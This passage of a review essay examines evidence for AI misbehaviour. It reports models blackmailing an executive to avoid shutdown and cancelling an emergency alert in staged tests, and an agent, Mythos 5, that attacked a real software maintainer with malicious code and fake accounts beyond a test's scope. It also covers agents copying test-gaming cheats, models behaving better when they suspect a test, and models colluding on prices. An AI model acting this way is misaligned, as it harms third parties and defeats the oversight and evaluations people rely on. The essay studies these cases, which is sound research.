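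Navaie compares this with aviation, where designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, though he warns against adopting any such number for AI. A little arithmetic shows why such targets are difficult. If a system's chance of failing in each trial is p, its chance of passing n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

as the highest failure rate that n clean trials leave reasonably possible. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, a researcher needs about 3 million trials without a failure. A popular chatbot can supply that many conversations quickly, but if one failure would be a catastrophe, running the trials in the world is exactly what everyone wants to avoid. The formula also assumes that the trials resemble later use. A model that can tell a test from real use, and behaves better in tests, breaks that assumption.

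*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a related case from risk management and asks why people should not care about both catastrophic and everyday risks from AI. This seems right, but the argument from irreversible harm defends only research on irreversible harm, and by Silva's count few conference papers are mainly about that. Much of the work on red-teaming and alignment training concerns rude, false or dangerous answers from chatbots, which people already meet in ordinary use and can usually recover from. Nothing stops researchers from collecting field evidence on these problems. They can reply that working on today's failures prepares them for worse ones, but then it would be useful to know how well that work succeeds outside the laboratory.

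### Weak feedback

Research on a harm that has not happened is also hard to evaluate, because if the harm never comes, nobody can easily tell whether the research prevented it. An engineer who adds a price limit to a trading program finds out fairly soon whether it stops bad orders. But researchers have to test a detector for scheming models on models deliberately trained to scheme, and a detector that catches 95 of 100 such models may do much worse on one that learned to scheme by itself.

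Google DeepMind's proxy tasks try to provide feedback anyway. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a response that mostly supports the new approach, warns that a proxy can drift from the real goal as researchers optimize for it (Goodhart's law). LaCroix made a similar objection to scoring programs by their agreement with the Moral Machine's users.

When real-world feedback is scarce, checks by other researchers matter more. Navaie looked for them in ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. Only one person coded the papers, and the sample was small enough that the true share with an independent check could be as high as 28%. Even so, the result suggests that alignment research does not often get outside checks, despite an unusual need for them.

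The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to start research before deployment, but that research may still need evidence from deployment. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied near misses as well as crashes. Deployed AI agents also produce small failures, which researchers can study without waiting for a catastrophe. Researchers who want to prevent an irreversible failure have more reason than most to collect these smaller ones.

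### Public concern and research effort

Critics of work on existential risk have long claimed that it distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, about current problems such as bias, or about AI's benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not tone. Everyone then rated what AI could do and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious the outcomes were.

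Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated immediate harms 0.42 points less serious on a ten-point scale, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third experiment, which had more participants, they rated these harms 0.11 points more serious, a difference that could easily be chance. Every group in that experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

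This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't displace other worries, at least for the few minutes the experiments covered, but weak evidence about research. A person can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a researcher's year or a $1 million grant spent on one project can't be spent on another. The experiments also sampled the public, whereas funders, managers and supervisors decide where research time and money go. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open whether talk of existential risk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

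The argument that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, and so draws attention away from current harms, also depends on the talk causing the investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers this argument and offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT set off the investment, which then made more people worry about existential risk.

Silva's counts measure research effort more directly. While safety papers multiplied, ethics papers also increased, from 318 in 2020 (4.6% of all papers accepted at these conferences) to 1,213 in 2025 (6.0%). Ethics research therefore did not shrink there, although it might have grown faster without the safety research.

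## Staged tests and observed behaviour of current AI agents

Some research on AI models descends directly from the Moral Machine. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, used the website's method to generate 50,000 dilemmas, described them in words, and asked four language models to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". (Because of the cost, GPT-4 received only 10,000.)

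GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 picked a case about 95% of the time, PaLM 2 almost always, and a small version of Llama 2 about 80% of the time. A larger version of Llama 2 hardly ever picked one, so Takemoto left it out. Refusing to choose whom a car should kill is arguably a sensible answer, but this method counts it as missing data. Similarly, users of the original website had no way to treat both groups equally.

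Like the public, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. PaLM 2 leaned slightly towards saving fewer people. When Takemoto asked it why it had saved the smaller group, it often answered, falsely, that fewer people would die, so its explanations were a poor guide to how it chose.

bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the test to 52 models. They calculated ΔP for each of the nine attributes, as Awad and colleagues had done for people, and combined the differences into one distance:

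distance = √ Σ (model's ΔP − people's ΔP)²

For example, a model that differed from people by 0.3 on four attributes and matched them on the other five would have a distance of √(4 × 0.09) = 0.6. The closest model, a version of GPT-4 from January 2024, had a distance of 0.6. The furthest, two small versions of Google's Gemma 2, had distances of about 2. Larger models tended to be closer to people, but newer models did not.

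Some updates reversed a preference. Early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash spared pedestrians over passengers only about 15% of the time (ΔP = −0.7), while a later version did so about 85% of the time (ΔP = +0.7). This reversal makes it hard to regard either preference as a moral principle that the model held.

The best justification for the dilemmas also no longer applies when a model answers them. A survey of people measures what they find acceptable, but a model's answer is direct evidence only of what it writes when asked that question. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto consider the answers relevant because carmakers are exploring language models for driving, but they admit that the large models closest to human opinion are too slow for decisions a car must make in milliseconds.

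### Blackmail at an invented company

Other researchers give a model the chance to act and record what it does. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put Claude Sonnet 3.6 in charge of email at Summit Bridge, a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. The researchers tested whether the model would threaten to expose the affair.

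They then tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so 80% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 79% of the time. In a more extreme scenario, some models cancelled an emergency alert, an action that would have led to a person's death.

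One objection is that the researchers left the models few other options. Fortune called an earlier version of the experiment "highly engineered" because the model could realistically only accept its replacement or try blackmail. The researchers largely agreed. In a passage that Willison reproduced, they wrote that real deployments usually offer "much more nuanced alternatives" and that they knew of no such behaviour outside experiments. They also published their code and hoped that others would make the tests more realistic.

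A simple calculation shows what the 96% does and does not measure:

cases per year = uses per year × chance that such a situation arises × chance of blackmail when it does

Suppose, with invented figures, that people use a model as an agent a billion times a year, and that it resorts to blackmail in 80% of the uses that resemble the Summit Bridge scenario. If one use in 100 million resembles the scenario, there would be 8 cases of blackmail a year. If one in a million does, there would be 800. The experiment estimated only the blackmail rate, and the estimate was probably too high, because a real agent could also complain to a manager or do nothing.

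Himmelreich's objection that cars will hardly ever face a trolley case also applies to Anthropic's blackmail experiment. But Anthropic observed the systems themselves, unlike the researchers who surveyed the public about cars, and its experiment showed that the models' safety training did not reliably prevent blackmail. A contrived case is enough to show this, just as one of Keeling's cases can expose a fault in a rule about minimising harm.

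The forum post *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* proposes studying how likely situations like those in staged tests are to arise in the real world. It also proposes measuring how strongly a set of instructions pushes a model towards drastic action, so that researchers could compare their own instructions with those that businesses write.

Developers may also train models to pass a famous test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the blackmail scenarios as fictional ethical dilemmas and reports attempts to train the misbehaviour away. Training directly on similar scenarios improved a model's score on the test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas worked better, even though those dilemmas were much less like the test. A good score on Summit Bridge is therefore weak evidence of good conduct elsewhere,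 unless we know how the developer achieved it.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, presents four further types of failure by later models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud.

### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested whether AI models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off some safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed in August that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations outside the test in 10 of 122 runs.

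Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of these in its 43 runs, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that AISI accepted that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

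In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 concluded that the website hosting the project was probably genuine, but inconsistently treated the developers on it as part of the exercise (iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*). One possible interpretation is that Mythos 5 made a mistake and would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was a real person.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this idea for AISI. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so software replaces the older part with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Mythos 5 then continued from the edited summary, while another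 program simulated the internet's responses so that nobody could be harmed.

In separate runs, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the situation instead of letting it continue the task. With about four additions to the summary, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. The attacks became rare only after the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

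An explicit prohibition greatly changed the model's conduct, while information about who would suffer changed only its answers. The prohibition might have worked even better in the user's instructions, where such a limit would normally appear.

This result suggests that a model's answers to moral dilemmas may not predict how it will behave. Mythos 5 correctly answered a direct question about the case in front of it but acted against that answer. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question, however. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

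Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the arguments models gave for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use such assistants have these files too, so the file is not evidence either way. The clearly invalid arguments all favoured the conclusion that let the model continue, so the researchers suspect "motivated reasoning". They think training that rewards completing tasks may be the cause, but they lacked the information about training needed to check.

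### Eight models in simulated challenges

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model has failed at a security challenge and could attack an unrelated third party instead. They tested eight models on these scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to the third party |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
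| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, the two zeros at the bottom, gave different reasons for holding back. In its reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly mentioned harm or the limits of the task. GPT-5.5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles, so a more capable model with GPT-5.5's tendencies might have gone ahead.

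Test results can also mislead when a model notices that it is being tested. It may attack a target it believes is fake when it would not attack a real one, or it may behave better than usual because it suspects that someone is checking its conduct. GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overestimate what it would do on the real internet. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models raised it much more often and attacked less.

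AISI's researchers could not determine whether those models had improved or had only become better at recognising a test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The blackmail experiments had raised the same problem. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. The researchers did not assign these conclusions at random, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between the runs.

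Users of the Moral Machine also knew that nobody would die. Knowing this matters less in a survey of opinion than in a test of conduct. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* similarly distinguishes testing what a model can do from testing what it will do. A model that suspects it is being tested still cannot solve problems beyond its ability, but it can behave well until the test ends.

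More realistic staging can reduce the problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models working as coding assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. The simulated transcripts were realistic enough that the models could not reliably tell them from records of real use, and the researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. This result is more reassuring than a clean result from Summit Bridge, though it covers only one kind of work.

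Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated. This seems right, given that in July Mythos 5 described a real person as part of a simulation. But the recommendation gives evaluators little guidance on how to interpret good behaviour by a model that has noticed the test.

### Looking for failures outside the tests

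Records of actual use could show how often such failures happen, but most of the large searches so far have looked for other kinds of failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search confirmed four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and found no others as serious.

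The four incidents in 481 million transcripts do not show how often Claude fails in use. The transcripts came mainly from tests, training and other internal work, and in most of them Claude apparently had no internet access, so such an incident could not have occurred. All four incidents happened during security tests by one outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet.

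The search does show that a failure can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic missed one incident from January 2026 in an earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts and found it only in August. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that recent incidents at several organisations had different causes, but that nobody was monitoring the agents in any of them. Anthropic's 2025 statement that it knew of no blackmail in real deployments was therefore only as informative as its monitoring.

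Another weakness of incident lists is that they include only events that somebody noticed and disclosed, and don't count the occasions when an agent could have failed in the same way but didn't. They can show that a type of failure happens outside a simulation, but not how often. The record of trading failures had the same weakness.

Studies of ordinary use mostly measure what people do with AI. Handa and colleagues found in 2025 that 37.2% of conversations with one widely used assistant concerned computing and mathematical occupations (cited in Vaid, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 2026). To learn which tasks AI agents are performing, UK AISI has examined 177,000 tools that agents use, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. Neither figure measures misconduct, but studies like these could help estimate the middle term in the blackmail calculation, because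 they show how common different situations are and therefore which ones are worth staging.

AISI has also based a staged test on real use. Its researchers studied how people ask whether they are talking to an AI, then turned those questions into a benchmark for text and speech in five languages. The benchmark still puts models in an artificial setting, but the researchers did not have to invent the questions. The Moral Machine's designers had no comparable record of real crashes to draw on.

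### Language models that set prices

Researchers who study language models have since taken up pricing software, which machine ethicists had passed over. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had a language model set each seller's price in a simulated market. In each round, the model received recent prices, sales and profits, along with its own earlier notes, and returned a new price and new notes.

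The models soon settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude and they could not communicate. Small differences in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went. A version that included a reminder that undercutting a rival usually increases sales led to lower prices than another version, though still above the competitive level. The models' notes often mentioned avoiding a price war, and further tests suggested that this concern helped keep prices up.

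This result removes one objection to the earlier experiments, that Q-learning programs learn too slowly for most real shops. A language model starts with considerable knowledge of business, and the runs by Fish and colleagues lasted only 300 rounds, which is less than a year if prices are set daily. A shopkeeper who wrote an innocent sentence about long-term profit in the model's instructions might get higher prices without knowing why, and a regulator who read the sentence would find no mention of collusion.

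*Institutional AI* (2026) describes experiments from 2024 in which firms run by language models divided several markets among themselves without communicating directly. It also cites Affonso's 2026 study of AI shopping assistants, in which platforms and sellers independently learned strategies that together exploited the assistants' biases and left consumers worse off.

All of these markets were simulated, so the results are not evidence that language models have raised prices in real shops. The economists who studied German petrol stations could infer which stations had adopted pricing software. A similar study of language models would need to identify the sellers that use them and, ideally, see the instructions those sellers wrote.

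### Cheating that spreads among agents

Programs that look harmless individually can together cause a flash crash, and Vaid's experiments suggest that language models can have a similar problem. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code only to pass the test, which the instructions prohibited.

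When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of all submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Among agents that could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

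Agents may copy a teammate's cheat because they treat its acceptance as permission, or because the code shows them how to pass a test that honest code cannot. To separate these explanations, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only whether the record marked it as accepted or rejected. Agents copied it much more often when it was marked as accepted, which supports the first explanation. But many still copied it when it was marked as rejected, which supports the second. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that saw them cheated anyway.

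Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share ended at 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

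An engineer who tested one of these agents alone would have found it fairly honest. Vaid concludes that developers should test agents in groups, where the agents can see one another's graded work. Most staged tests in this field still put a single model in a single situation, which is also how the self-driving dilemma worked.

The cheating stopped when the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. It also had a clean record in AISI's simulated challenges, but the newer Anthropic models often suspected an alignment test there, and a similar suspicion may have affected its behaviour here.

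Vaid's tasks were less contrived than Summit Bridge, because faulty tests are common in programming and Vaid did not have to invent an affair or a threat. But every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Nobody yet knows how often a first cheat appears in teams of agents that companies already use. The companies could find out by checking the shared records for code that passes a test without solving the problem.
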